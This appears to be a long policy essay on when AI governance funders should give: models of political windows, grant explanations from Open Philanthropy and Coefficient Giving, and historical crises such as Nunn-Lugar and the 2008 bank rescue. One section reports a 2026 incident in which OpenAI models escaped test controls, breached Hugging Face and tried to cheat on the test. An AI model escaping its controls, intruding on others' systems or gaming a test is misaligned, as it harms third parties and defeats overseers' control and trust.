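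The answer depends on measuring *d* properly. A study of how to inspect AI laboratories might take two years to write, but it prevents nothing until a legislature acts and an agency hires inspectors. If that takes another four years, *d* is six. The formula also overvalues a regulator that opens a month before transformative AI arrives, and undervalues a think tank that can brief officials while it is still growing.

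### Adding a political window

A new law needs a policy window as well as time. The following illustration combines the two, using invented numbers.

Suppose policy windows open at random at an average rate of λ a year, and transformative AI arrives at random at a rate of μ a year. A proposal takes *s* years to prepare. It succeeds if a window opens after it is ready and before transformative AI arrives.

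If windows recur, the funder can afford to miss one. The proposal has to be ready before transformative AI arrives, which has probability e^(−μ*s*). A window then has to open before transformative AI does, which has probability λ/(λ+μ). The chance of success is therefore:

e^(−μ*s*) · λ/(λ+μ)

If there will only ever be one window, it also has to stay closed during the *s* years of preparation. This has probability e^(−λ*s*), so the chance of success falls to:

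e^(−(λ+μ)*s*) · λ/(λ+μ)

Let λ be 0.2 and μ be 0.1, so that the average wait is five years for a window and ten years for transformative AI. The table compares a proposal that takes one year to prepare with one that takes four.

| | Chance of success, 1 year | Chance of success, 4 years | Advantage of the faster proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows recur | 60% | 45% | 1.35 times |
| Only one window | 49% | 20% | 2.46 times |

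If windows recur, the slower proposal is therefore the better choice when it is at least 35% more valuable, but if there is only one window, it has to be about two and a half times as valuable.

Whether windows recur matters so much because a single window acts as a second deadline, which in this example is likely to come before transformative AI. If windows recur, their frequency does not affect the comparison, because λ/(λ+μ) is the same for both proposals and cancels out. The faster proposal's advantage is then e^(3μ), which depends only on AI timelines. If there is only one window, the advantage is e^(3(λ+μ)), which also depends on how soon the window is likely to open.

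Longer AI timelines do little to help the slower proposal if there is only one window. Setting μ to 0.045, which roughly matches Ord's 1 in 5 chance over five years, reduces the faster proposal's advantage from 1.35 to 1.14 if windows recur. With only one window, the advantage is still about 2.1. A funder who believes there is one last political window therefore has a strong reason to hurry even if transformative AI is probably decades away.

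An intermediate case may be more realistic. If each window has an even chance of being the last, the advantage of speed is about 1.8. A 2026 appeal for faster giving, *we need unhobbled donors*, warns that "political windows are closing" ahead of the US midterm elections. Elections recur, but the appeal also argues that what happens in 2026 will shape what candidates run on in 2028. If so, a later window may still open but be less useful, and the advantage lies between the two rows of the table.

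The illustration treats windows and AI progress as independent. If faster progress brings more windows, slow projects benefit only from those that open late enough for them to use. A funder can also pay for a rough draft in the first year and keep improving it, which offers some protection if a window opens early without abandoning the longer project.

### Whether the field underrates slow work

Ord thinks governments and academics do too little to prepare for early transformative AI. He suspects that people already working on the problem may have gone too far the other way, betting on an early date instead of just hedging against it. He concludes that they are probably underrating work that needs five or more years to pay off. He admits that he doesn't know how the field divides its effort, and only counts of staff and budgets could settle that question.

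Ord's examples of slow work include foundational research, founding an organisation, training students in AI governance and advancing in a government career. Placement can therefore be slow work too, and Ord is not complaining that it has displaced research. He also warns against tailoring plans to current politics. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, two more presidential elections will have passed, and the companies that build it may not be the ones leading the field today.

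The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepts much of this but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. Greenblatt puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. A five-year project that must pay off before then therefore keeps only half its value. Greenblatt also argues that people can have more effect if timelines are short, because fewer people are working on the problem, the danger is greater, and the world will have changed less.

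Greenblatt expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if timelines turn out to be long, but thinks the reverse is less true. In policy, this depends on the kind of work. A specialist who joins a congressional office to help with this year's bill may still be advising legislators in 2035, while a campaign for the same bill probably has less lasting effect. Greenblatt also supports some slow work, and has argued elsewhere that funders underinvest in building a community of people who care about the long-term future.

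In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests planning for a date at about the 30th percentile of one's distribution as a compromise. On Kokotajlo's forecast, that is early 2029. One of his reasons is that someone who prepares for an early date can change plans if it passes, while someone who prepares for a late one may have no time to adjust. He makes an exception for work that has to proceed in stages, such as some international agreements. He also notes that anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unlikely to listen to safety advocates has a political reason to plan for later.

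MacAskill and Mia Taylor had already questioned the case for focusing on short timelines in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They separate how likely a timeline is from how much good someone could do if it came true. For work on preventing AI takeover, they think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should lean towards short timelines, while funders should plan for dates closer to 2035 because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. They call the paper a rough research note and say some of its estimates could easily have come out differently on another day, though the difficulty of spending that much quickly doesn't depend on those estimates.

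## What funders wrote when they made the grants

A funder who gives early because of a deadline has good reason to mention the deadline when explaining the grant. Open Philanthropy published long explanations of some of its early AI decisions and continued after it became Coefficient Giving, so outsiders can follow its stated reasons over ten years. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky wrote about a 20-year window. The explanations from 2019 and 2020 contain almost nothing about a deadline. By 2025, the funder was writing about a much shorter one.

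### 2016: an urgent cause and slow work

Karnofsky treated even a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years as a reason to act that year. If he had thought the chance was negligible, he would still have made AI a focus area for Open Philanthropy, but with a lower priority.

Karnofsky was in more of a hurry to learn about AI than to make grants. Open Philanthropy committed senior staff time to the subject in 2016 but wasn't sure it would find any very large grants to make. Its staff asked 35 AI researchers to talk, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and had held 25 of these conversations by the time he wrote. He wanted plenty of advice like this before any major grant, because he thought well-meant work on AI could easily do harm.

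Karnofsky also called the work of supporting fields and institutions as they grow "necessarily slow". It meant choosing groups for their leaders and mission more than for their immediate plans. He thought that regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, since it could delay useful systems or drive research abroad, and he used the deadline to argue for building expertise rather than for new laws. He was open to funding institutions that could judge when governments should step in, even if they spent the foreseeable future arguing that governments should not.

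### The founding of CSET

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended giving Georgetown University $55 million, spread over five years, to set up a think tank called the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its first subject would be AI and national security. Much of Open Philanthropy's public explanation, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, is about people.

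Jason Matheny, who led the new centre, had run IARPA, the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies. He also sat on a national commission on AI that Congress had created in 2018. Open Philanthropy thought nobody else combined his government experience with his attention to technological risk and his interest in doing good cost-effectively. His founding team included William Hannas, previously the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science; Dewey Murdick, a data scientist who had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security; and James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest court. It also included Michael Sulmeyer, who had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon; Ben Buchanan, who studied cybersecurity at Georgetown; and Helen Toner, who had been an analyst at Open Philanthropy before moving to Beijing to study Chinese AI.

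Open Philanthropy argued that AI was more likely to benefit society if policymakers understood it. It reasoned that if research kept advancing quickly, people would demand government action more often. Major funding decisions or regulations could then do a lot of good or harm, depending on details that were hard to foresee in 2019, so good advice could make a large difference.

It also agreed with the former navy secretary Richard Danzig, whose report *Technology Roulette* it cited, that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority. A country can lead the world in AI and still suffer an accident or help start an arms race that makes everyone less safe.

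Open Philanthropy expected the occasions for good advice to become more common, and it wanted policymakers to have such advice "over the long run", so it was not describing a closing window. It did call the grant "the best chance we can expect to see for some time" to fill an important gap. That is a kind of urgency, but it came from the rare availability of this team and could arise in any policy field.

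The short-window argument may still have influenced the grant. The explanation refers readers to Open Philanthropy's earlier writing for the general case on AI, which includes Karnofsky's 20-year figure. One reason it gives for the grant's size is that a new centre needs a long commitment, which fits the premise that governance capacity takes years to build. But the stated reasons for the grant would be almost as strong if transformative AI were 60 years away.

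Open Philanthropy listed four risks, two of them about acting too soon and none about CSET being too late. One was that CSET might have little useful advice to give, because the benefits and risks of advanced AI were still speculative and poorly understood. Another was that drawing attention to AI and security could do harm by leading to premature regulation. The other two were that Matheny might leave, in which case Open Philanthropy would need to reconsider its support, and that a new organisation might run into unexpected trouble.

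Open Philanthropy recommended two more grants before the first five years were up: $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million over three years that August. Both were for general support, which a grantee can spend as it sees fit. The three grants total $101.92 million. Open Philanthropy later let Matheny allocate $6 million at RAND, which suggests that its confidence in him didn't depend on where he worked.

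### Sign uncertainty in the 2020 review

Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grant, wrote Open Philanthropy's December 2020 review of its AI governance grants. The review opens with the Nunn-Lugar Act, a 1991 law on securing Soviet nuclear weapons, as an example of what funders might hope for. Muehlhauser expected the AI capabilities that worried him to arrive "in the coming decades".

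He listed 37 grants since 2015 and roughly estimated how much of each had gone to governance. His estimate was over 90% for 22 of them, 14 of which were from 2020. He attributed the year-to-year swings to staff time and to which opportunities turned up, so the 2020 figure may not reflect acceleration.

His priorities began with research into how AI might develop and which policy goals would help, followed by work on goals that already looked good, such as better ways to check that advanced systems are safe. Scholarships and career advice would bring capable people into the field, and grantees such as CSET would train and advise governments and companies.

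Muehlhauser put research first partly because of sign uncertainty. Tighter regulation, for example, might backfire by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics more cooperative through economic growth, or it might leave too little time to make the technology safe. He gave an example of how much this kind of doubt costs. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value depends on what happens the rest of the time:

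- If it otherwise does nothing, the value is (0.4 × 100) + (0.6 × 0) = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000.
- If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the value is (0.4 × 100) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 0) = 20 units, or one for every $50,000.

The second grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm, yet it is worth only half as much as the first. Open Philanthropy practised what it called hits-based giving, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. It could more easily tolerate grants that achieve nothing than grants that do damage, because damage offsets the gains from the successes.

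The same numbers can be used to calculate when a deadline should override caution, although Muehlhauser didn't do this. If a year of research would reveal whether the second grant was going to do harm, the funder could avoid the harmful cases and get 40 units instead of 20. But the opportunity might disappear during that year. If the chance of that is *q*, waiting is worth 40(1 − *q*), which is more than 20 as long as *q* is below one half. A funder who followed this reasoning would spend at once only if they thought the window was more likely than not to close within the year. The threshold would be lower if the research were expensive or unreliable.

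Muehlhauser had no settled list of policy goals in 2020 because his views on what would help were still changing. He also thought it was understandable that others neglected transformative AI, since the problem was speculative and might be impossible to work on until later. A funder who believed the last window was about to close would probably have found that neglect harder to excuse.

### Twelve ideas after ChatGPT

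In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Muehlhauser did publish a list. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, offered policies that he thought would probably reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Many of them apply only to "frontier" models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones:

- Five would give the government more control over models and chips. They were export controls on frontier models, security features built into advanced chips, tracking of those chips with licences for large clusters, licences to develop frontier models, and ways to shut down large computing centres quickly.
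- Four would put duties on developers, covering information security, safety testing with an independent auditor, the reporting of incidents, and legal liability for harm.
- Three would help safety work along, through public funding for AI safety research, public funding for information security research, and an antitrust exemption for companies that cooperate on safety.

This was a large change from 2016 and 2019, when the funder worried that regulation would come too soon. Muehlhauser was speaking for himself and disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board. He now called an AI catastrophe "a plausible and urgent concern" and observed that politics sometimes shifts quickly and unexpectedly. He gave no date for either kind of deadline. He said he was publishing because many people had asked him for ideas.

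To his knowledge, nobody had worked out any of the twelve in enough detail for a government to adopt immediately, although experts had begun drafting most of them. In Kingdon's terms, attention had arrived before the policy stream was ready. The earlier documents suggest that the cause was doubt about regulation, rather than urgency drawing funds away from slower work on institutions. Open Philanthropy had spent years worrying that regulation was premature and that it couldn't tell good policies from bad ones. A funder with those doubts has little reason to pay for draft bills, however much time it thinks it has.

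The list also contains an example of sign uncertainty. In April 2023, Muehlhauser weakly expected subsidies for American chip manufacturing and public money for AI research to do more harm than good, partly because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner. A year earlier, he had weakly favoured both. If Open Philanthropy had funded a campaign for them in 2022, it would have backed policies that its own head of AI governance soon came to doubt.

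### The narrow window of 2025

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving appealed to other donors to fund AI safety, writing that recent developments left "a narrow window of opportunity for philanthropic funding to make a leveraged difference". One development was that OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached the company's "High" risk threshold for biological and chemical misuse. Another was a survey in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated that AI able to match top virologists on certain tests would make a human-caused epidemic five times as likely in a given year by 2028. Models reached some of those abilities within months of the survey.

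The appeal describes a window for donors, not legislators, and does not specify what will close it. The appeal's other reasons were that the field needed varied donors, that money was short, and that other donors could correct the main funder's mistakes. All of these would hold without a deadline. Coefficient Giving also wrote that there were many more concrete opportunities than in the recent past, partly because politicians had become more interested. That is a reason to give now, but it suggests that the window had been opening.

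The appeal was also meant to raise money from people who could give at least $250,000 a year, and fundraisers benefit from sounding urgent. The funder's decisions about its own staff and money are better evidence of what it believed. A month later, Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team* advertised for a chief of staff for the catastrophic-risk division. One sample task was a memo on how much of the division's work was betting on short timelines, and how it could move in either direction. The largest funder in the field apparently had no ready answer to that question at the end of 2025.

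Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) helps to date the change. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, had worked mostly on global health and at first doubted that AI was as important as his colleagues thought. He had started each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow. By March 2026 he was struck by how much more accurate the people with short timelines had been. He wrote that the leadership had been focusing more on short timelines "in recent months", though preparing for them had been a goal since early 2025. He still preferred long-term growth to a dramatic increase in AI giving during 2026, if the two conflicted.

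Later in 2026 Coefficient Giving reported committing $352 million to AI safety, security and field-building in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. A typical grant now needed approval from only one person besides its investigator. Coefficient Giving's first reason for speeding up was shorter timelines. It also expected a wave of new philanthropic money and wanted organisations to be large enough to use it.

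### What the work on short timelines covers

Claire Zabel, who used to run Coefficient Giving's work on building the field, leads its short-timelines team. *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a 2026 Coefficient Giving hiring page, gives the team the broad job of making sure that money improves outcomes wherever it can if transformative AI comes soon. The team can make grants, and it also does research, recruits founders, brings people together and works with companies.

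A separate listing from mid-2026, Coefficient Giving's *Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)*, states the short-window argument most clearly of any of these documents. It calls transformative AI plausible within one to four years and says that, if timelines are short, much of the good philanthropy can do this decade "may be concentrated into a small window". It adds that preparing for short timelines and being wrong is likely to be a much smaller mistake than failing to prepare.

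Little of the research in that listing concerns government, though the preparedness of public institutions is one of its many topics. One group of researchers would look for projects that could use tens of billions of dollars, such as securing computing power for nonprofits while AI is rapidly improving itself. Another would study which physical technologies AI might make possible, such as nanotechnology or self-replicating machines, and when. Funding for work on short timelines therefore doesn't necessarily include money for congressional fellowships.

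Most policy grants come from other teams. Muehlhauser's governance team directed over $140 million in 2025, more than twice the CSET founding grant. In July 2026 its US work began moving to Caleb Watney, who had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) quotes him on the need for capable institutions, many of which don't exist yet, and for "well-vetted ideas on the shelf". Coefficient Giving also wanted his team to help build cross-party support for AI governance that "survives changes in power". These aims suit a funder that expects to need policies and allies for several years. Coefficient Giving's request for governance proposals also covers legal frameworks and drafting.

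Urgency also seems to affect what Coefficient Giving wants to fund. The 2026 hiring page that describes timelines as shortening also lists a role for a political strategist with experience of running or funding advocacy. This fits the hypothesis that urgency favours advocacy, but the page doesn't link the role to shorter timelines, and it also lists roles for technical policy specialists. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a grantmaker's post from the same year, reports that as timelines shortened, the team put more effort into creating organisations to fill gaps for which it had received no good applications. Examples include a scorecard for AI companies, technology for verifying agreements, and specialised outside auditors. By the grantmaker's account, urgency did change what the team funded, but it led the team to found new organisations, some of which would do slow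 technical work.

### Other funders

EA Funds, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, set up the Transformative AI Fund in 2026. *Transformative AI Fund* describes its grants, typically between $10,000 and $150,000, as "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure". *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* explains that the fund is betting on the arrival of a lot of philanthropic money, which the field does not yet have enough organisations to use. The fund would therefore have reason to seed new groups before other donors' money arrives, even if AI progress stalled and no legislature were interested. Coefficient Giving gives the same deadline as its second reason for speed.

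Good Ventures, which provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, has its own timetable for giving. In the conversation that Stanford PACS published, Cari Tuna recalled that the staff who became Coefficient Giving at first concentrated on building the capacity to give away her and Dustin Moskovitz's wealth. She added that in recent years the couple had been approaching a "spend-down rate", a pace at which a fortune eventually runs out. Part of the growth in AI grants may therefore come from the donors' long-standing intention to give more once they had the staff to do it, which has nothing to do with forecasts. Tuna's account isn't an independent check on Coefficient Giving's reasons, because the two organisations choose grants together.

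### Reasons given at the time and reasons added later

In a section of his 2026 letter on how early bets compound, Berger was proud that the organisation had started funding AI safety seven years before ChatGPT. He cited a 2019 grant of $250,000 to a student project that became a large training programme for AI safety researchers. Coefficient Giving later called the early work of Muehlhauser, Zabel and a colleague "prescient". The timing looks good in hindsight, since CSET had been running for almost four years when ChatGPT appeared, the kind of head start that is valuable under Kingdon's theory.

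But a funder could be early for an opening without having predicted it. Berger recalled that the first AI grants "felt highly speculative at the time", and that a lack of talent and of clear strategy held the funder back. Berger and Oehlsen similarly describe the early work as building institutions and supporting people entering the field. Neither account describes the funder as trying to beat a political deadline in 2019. Anyone who presents the CSET grant as a bet on a short window has to draw most of the urgency from Karnofsky's 2016 essay or from what happened after 2022.

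The grant pages may also omit reasons that mattered in private. Muehlhauser reviewed the public explanation of the CSET grant but didn't write it, and CSET's staff checked it before publication. CSET wanted the trust of generals and of senators from both parties, so it had reason to prefer sober language, and its funder may have held back a forecast that would have sounded strange in Washington in 2019. The reference checks on Matheny were confidential. Other entries are too short to reveal much. One describes a $1.1 million grant to a fund for skilled immigration in three sentences, which cover its purpose, its leader and the programme it belongs to. The grant pages also don't show which proposals the funder turned down, or whether it rejected any for being too slow.

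The lack of a deadline in the 2019 explanation is therefore weak evidence that nobody had one in mind. The risks it lists are somewhat better evidence, because Open Philanthropy did not have to mention that its largest AI grant might be premature, and a funder who privately feared being too late would have had little reason to bring that up. Only the internal memos behind the decision could settle the question.

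## Past crises and the case for drafting policy in advance

A shelf-ready proposal is a policy drafted before a crisis so that a government can adopt it quickly when one comes. When ChatGPT made AI a political issue, Muehlhauser knew of no proposal detailed enough for a government to adopt. People who want funders to pay for these drafts usually argue from history. gabsherm claims that earlier proposals and relationships almost entirely determine what Congress passes after a crisis, citing the 2008 bank rescue, a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, and the PATRIOT Act of 2001. Open Philanthropy took inspiration from a fourth law, the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991.

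| Law | Earlier work | When it was ready | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn-Lugar Act, December 1991 | Harvard study of Soviet nuclear weapons | Three months after the failed Soviet coup | Foundations |
| Bank rescue, October 2008 | Treasury memo with four options | Five months before Lehman Brothers failed | Government |
| Cyber incident-reporting law, March 2022 | Report of a commission that Congress created | Nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public | Government |
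| PATRIOT Act, October 2001 | Officials' proposals for wider surveillance | Before the attacks of September 2001 | Government |

Foundations paid for the preparation in only one of these cases, and in that case nobody had a bill ready when the crisis began.

### The Nunn-Lugar Act

In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried and failed to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The Soviet Union had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and was falling apart. Republics other than Russia held 3,429 strategic warheads (National Security Archive, *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991*, 2016). Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed using part of the US defence budget for humanitarian aid and for securing the weapons. The White House gave them little support, many in Congress saw the plan as foreign aid, and Nunn and Aspin withdrew it in mid-November.

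In *Nunn-Lugar Report*, the historian Benjamin Soskis (2013) collected accounts of what happened next. Six days after the withdrawal, Ashton Carter of Harvard briefed Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar on a new study, *Soviet Nuclear Fission* (Carter, Miller and colleagues, 1991), which warned that Soviet control of the weapons could break down. The Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation had funded the task force behind the study, and Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, had arranged the meeting. Carter stayed afterwards to draft a bill with three Senate aides. Two days later he repeated the briefing for 16 senators. The Senate passed the bill by 86 votes to 8 before the end of the month, and President Bush signed it on 12 December.

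The results were impressive. By 2013, according to Open Philanthropy, the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and over 900 intercontinental missiles.

But Carter and the aides wrote the bill after the briefing rather than in advance, and Carter's team finished the study three months after the coup. The foundations had paid for the experts and their contacts much earlier. Carnegie had funded research and US-Soviet meetings on avoiding nuclear war since 1983, and in 1989 MacArthur gave the Brookings Institution $5 million over five years for related work. Carter had often met both senators at Carnegie-sponsored events. An official who had worked on the Harvard project recalled that Carter didn't go to the meeting to pitch a particular programme, and that Nunn's interest sped up the team's work.

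One bill failed and a similar one succeeded within two weeks, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to the briefing because several other things also changed. Nunn gained a Republican partner, the new proposal focused more narrowly on weapons, and Soviet officials came to Washington to ask for help. Soskis thinks Nunn might have passed a similar law without the study, though almost certainly not as fast. With the Soviet Union weeks from collapse, that speed may have been the most valuable result of the foundations' funding.

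They also funded people who later ran the programme. William Perry, who had worked with Carter on the research, became secretary of defence, and Carter became the assistant secretary responsible for carrying out the law. Nunn-Lugar is therefore better evidence for long-term spending on research and relationships, and perhaps on placement, than for keeping finished bills ready.

### The bank rescue

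gabsherm writes that the terms of the 2008 bank rescue came largely from a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. One of the people who did the drafting remembers it differently. Swagel (2009), in *The Financial Crisis*, describes the episode from his time as the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy.

In February 2008, the treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, asked his staff to explore options with the Federal Reserve, according to a draft account from Brookings (2018). After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March, Swagel and his colleague Neel Kashkari wrote the memo later known as "break the glass", which went through more than a dozen versions by the end of April. It gave four ways to help banks that were short of capital: buy their bad assets, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages with a government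 guarantee. They had in mind a $500 billion fund. In September, after Lehman Brothers had failed, the Treasury sent Congress its famous three-page draft bill.

Swagel saw no chance that Congress would approve any of the four before the system was close to collapse, when it might be too late. When Paulson finally went to Congress, he asked for $700 billion to buy bad assets. Swagel thinks a request to buy stakes in banks would have failed, because House Republicans would have refused to let the government own them. Congress passed the law in early October. As markets kept falling, the Treasury used the money to buy stakes in banks after all.

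The memo was useful partly because it covered more than one option, so officials had already thought through the policy they ended up using. The law was also broad enough to allow it. However, the switch led many people in Congress and the press to stop believing the Treasury's explanations. Swagel credits the bank stakes and a guarantee of bank debt with eventually helping to steady the system. He also concedes that readers will find his account defensive.

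Swagel's history includes another example that advocates rarely mention. In October 2007 the Treasury developed a plan to prevent foreclosures by subsidising borrowers' interest rates. Congress was reluctant to help people who had bought homes they couldn't afford, and the Bush administration never ran the plan at the necessary scale. The Obama administration introduced a refined version in March 2009. The plan was still usable after 17 months and a change of party, which is what a funder would want from a proposal drafted in advance.

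### Cyberattacks and surveillance

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, whose members included sitting legislators, published more than 80 recommendations in March 2020. That December, news broke that hackers had entered US government networks through software made by SolarWinds. gabsherm credits the commission's work for a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, and estimates that the government carried out roughly 80% of the commission's recommendations within five years.

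This is the closest match to the idea of a shelf-ready proposal, but the hack may have done less to get the law passed than the story suggests. Congress took 15 months to pass it, and during that time a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier. Days before the SolarWinds hack became public, both chambers had also passed an annual defence bill that included a number of the commission's other recommendations. The commission, which had legislators among its members, could evidently get ideas adopted without a crisis. The reporting law's passage doesn't show that it worked, since it left the detailed duties to a rule that the cybersecurity agency CISA still had to write.

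Officials had wanted wider surveillance powers for years before the PATRIOT Act, and Congress had rejected some similar powers after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, as gabsherm recounts, existing proposals became the basis of the act. The government later used one section of it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, until Congress ended the practice in 2015.

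This precedent should trouble a funder who worries about sign uncertainty. The drafters were well prepared and got most of what they wanted, but critics of the surveillance would say that their success did harm. A crisis makes it easier to pass whatever is ready, and the kind of broad wording that let the Treasury change course in 2008 can also let an agency do things that legislators never discussed. Many of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers had expiry dates, which at least forced Congress to look at them again. Anyone drafting emergency powers over AI companies could include expiry dates too.

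### Chatham House and the next AI crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues apply these lessons to international agreements in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a report from the London think tank Chatham House. They think binding cooperation on AI is nearly impossible at present, because the United States and China are competing for an advantage and companies spend far more on AI than governments spend on overseeing it. A crisis might briefly make cooperation possible, so they think governments should prepare for one.

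They compare three crises that they chose because the responses differed:

- The 2008 financial crisis led to stricter international rules on bank capital and to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system.
- The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganised its cyber response, but little changed internationally.
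- COVID-19 killed an estimated 19 to 36 million people, yet produced little lasting international machinery for dealing with similar threats.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if it hurts all the major powers, has a clear cause, and occurs in a field with trusted experts and working institutions. A simultaneous failure of AI systems at banks around the world might meet all of these conditions, while an engineered pandemic of disputed origin would probably fail to meet most of them.

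The pattern comes from three cases, and other explanations fit it. The report also argues mostly for governance capacity. It recommends "off-the-shelf" treaties but spends more space on who would act in a crisis. It proposes formal emergency roles for the government institutes that test AI models, private channels between governments, and agreed red lines that would trigger a response if crossed.

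The report's example of a draft treaty that proved useful is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of powerful greenhouse gases. A full American draft existed years before other governments were willing to agree. This shows that a draft can remain useful for years, but no sudden disaster prompted the agreement.

Simulations give some support for preparing agreements early. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report that international negotiations were too slow during the imagined crisis, and that governments depended on whatever the AI developer chose to tell them. A treaty prepared in advance would help with the delay, but it would do little about the missing information unless it also gave governments a right to that information before the crisis began.

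*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* recommends the system used in humanitarian aid, which assigns a lead agency to each area, such as health or shelter, and keeps capacity ready between emergencies. Aid organisations developed it after their poor response to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Their preparation helped in later crises, so the precedent is reassuring only if the world can withstand a poor response to the first AI disaster.

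### Checklists and the Hugging Face incident

An AI policy memo written for an event in early 2026 urged every AI organisation to prepare for a moment like February 2020, just before COVID-19 took over politics. It reasoned that nobody has time to think once politicians are in emergency mode, so they fall back on what they already know. It recommended that each organisation choose the one to three crises it thinks most likely to make AI the top issue in American life, list specific tasks for each, and update the lists twice a year. The organisation should then use the lists to identify what it lacks, such as a relationship with the staff of a particular committee. The memo also warned that an organisation that declares an emergency too early could damage everyone else's credibility, and predicted that most would therefore act too late.

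A possible trial came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped the controls on an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) adds that the models were trying to cheat on the test.

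The memo's author later heard from some readers that planning of this kind had been very helpful in responding to the incident. This is weak evidence because it is second-hand, comes from the person who proposed the method, and doesn't include what anyone did differently or whether any official changed their mind. The author also described the incident as a smaller case than the one considered in the memo.

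### What a usable draft contains

Many AI policy ideas are not developed enough for a checklist to help. Some advocates call an idea "orphaned" if researchers have proposed it but nobody has written it out in full or taken it to people who could adopt it. A 2025 catalogue lists eleven, including a promise by AI companies to share extreme profits, compulsory insurance, a crisis hotline between governments, and the monitoring of large computing clusters. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed the profit-sharing clause in 2020 and suggested rates. Five years later, as far as the catalogue's author knew, nobody had drafted wording that a company could put in its charter.

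One policy idea is that the government could require owners of advanced AI chips to register them. A draft of that policy would put the Department of Energy in charge, give it three full-time staff to collect and check annual reports, list the chips covered, and set a penalty for owners who don't report. Writing out these details exposes problems that writers can avoid in a general paper. When the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote its model bill, it learned that the standards agency it might have put in charge didn't want to enforce anything.

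Swagel similarly writes that when academics say the government should "force" a bank to do something, their next sentence should identify the section of US law that allows it. A proposal to force an AI developer to pause a training run should also identify the law that allows it or, if there is none, include the legal power that would be needed.

Details also go out of date quickly. A chip register drafted in 2025 might have named Nvidia's A100 and H100, which newer chips have since overtaken. To avoid this problem, Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that a ready agreement should have a fixed core that sets out its scope and main duties, separate modules that governments can choose according to the crisis, and a procedure for amendments. They also suggest that it should rely on existing bodies for enforcement where possible. In the chip example, the duty to register would be the core, and an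 agency would keep the list of chips.

A politician also has to be able to read the draft. In 2026 the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting ran a competition for policy advice written for an official with 15 minutes to read it and 48 hours to make a recommendation. Entrants received a four-page template and forecasts on five AI scenarios, and had to set out the options and recommend one to a named leader. The 29 entries covered subjects such as autonomous weapons and a crash in the market for AI chips, and the organisers planned to take the best to decision-makers. The competition shows that people can write short advice on request, but it doesn't show that officials want such advice from outsiders.

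Drafting every policy idea would be a mistake. Easier visas for AI researchers might strengthen the American lead and reduce the pressure to race, or they might make espionage easier. Compulsory insurance might make companies more careful, or less careful because somebody else would pay. A funder who can't tell which effect is more likely has reason to leave such a policy undrafted, since a crisis could turn it into law before anyone had settled the question. Some ideas may therefore be neglected for good reasons. Still, a rough draft can be a cheap way to find out whether an idea is workable.

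### Whether to count on a warning shot

This preparation assumes that a shock will come, that people will connect it to AI, and that it will make them want roughly the right policy. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Anton Leicht doubts all three assumptions. He compares AI advocates to the French planners of the 1930s, who saw the threat from Germany and strengthened the Maginot Line. The fortifications suited the previous war, and in 1940 the German army went around them.

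Leicht's first worry is that rapid progress may not produce a useful shock. If safeguards stop minor criminals, the first serious attack might come from a determined group and be very large. Near misses rarely make national news. Job losses could be so gradual that they cause a crisis only after they have done most of their damage.

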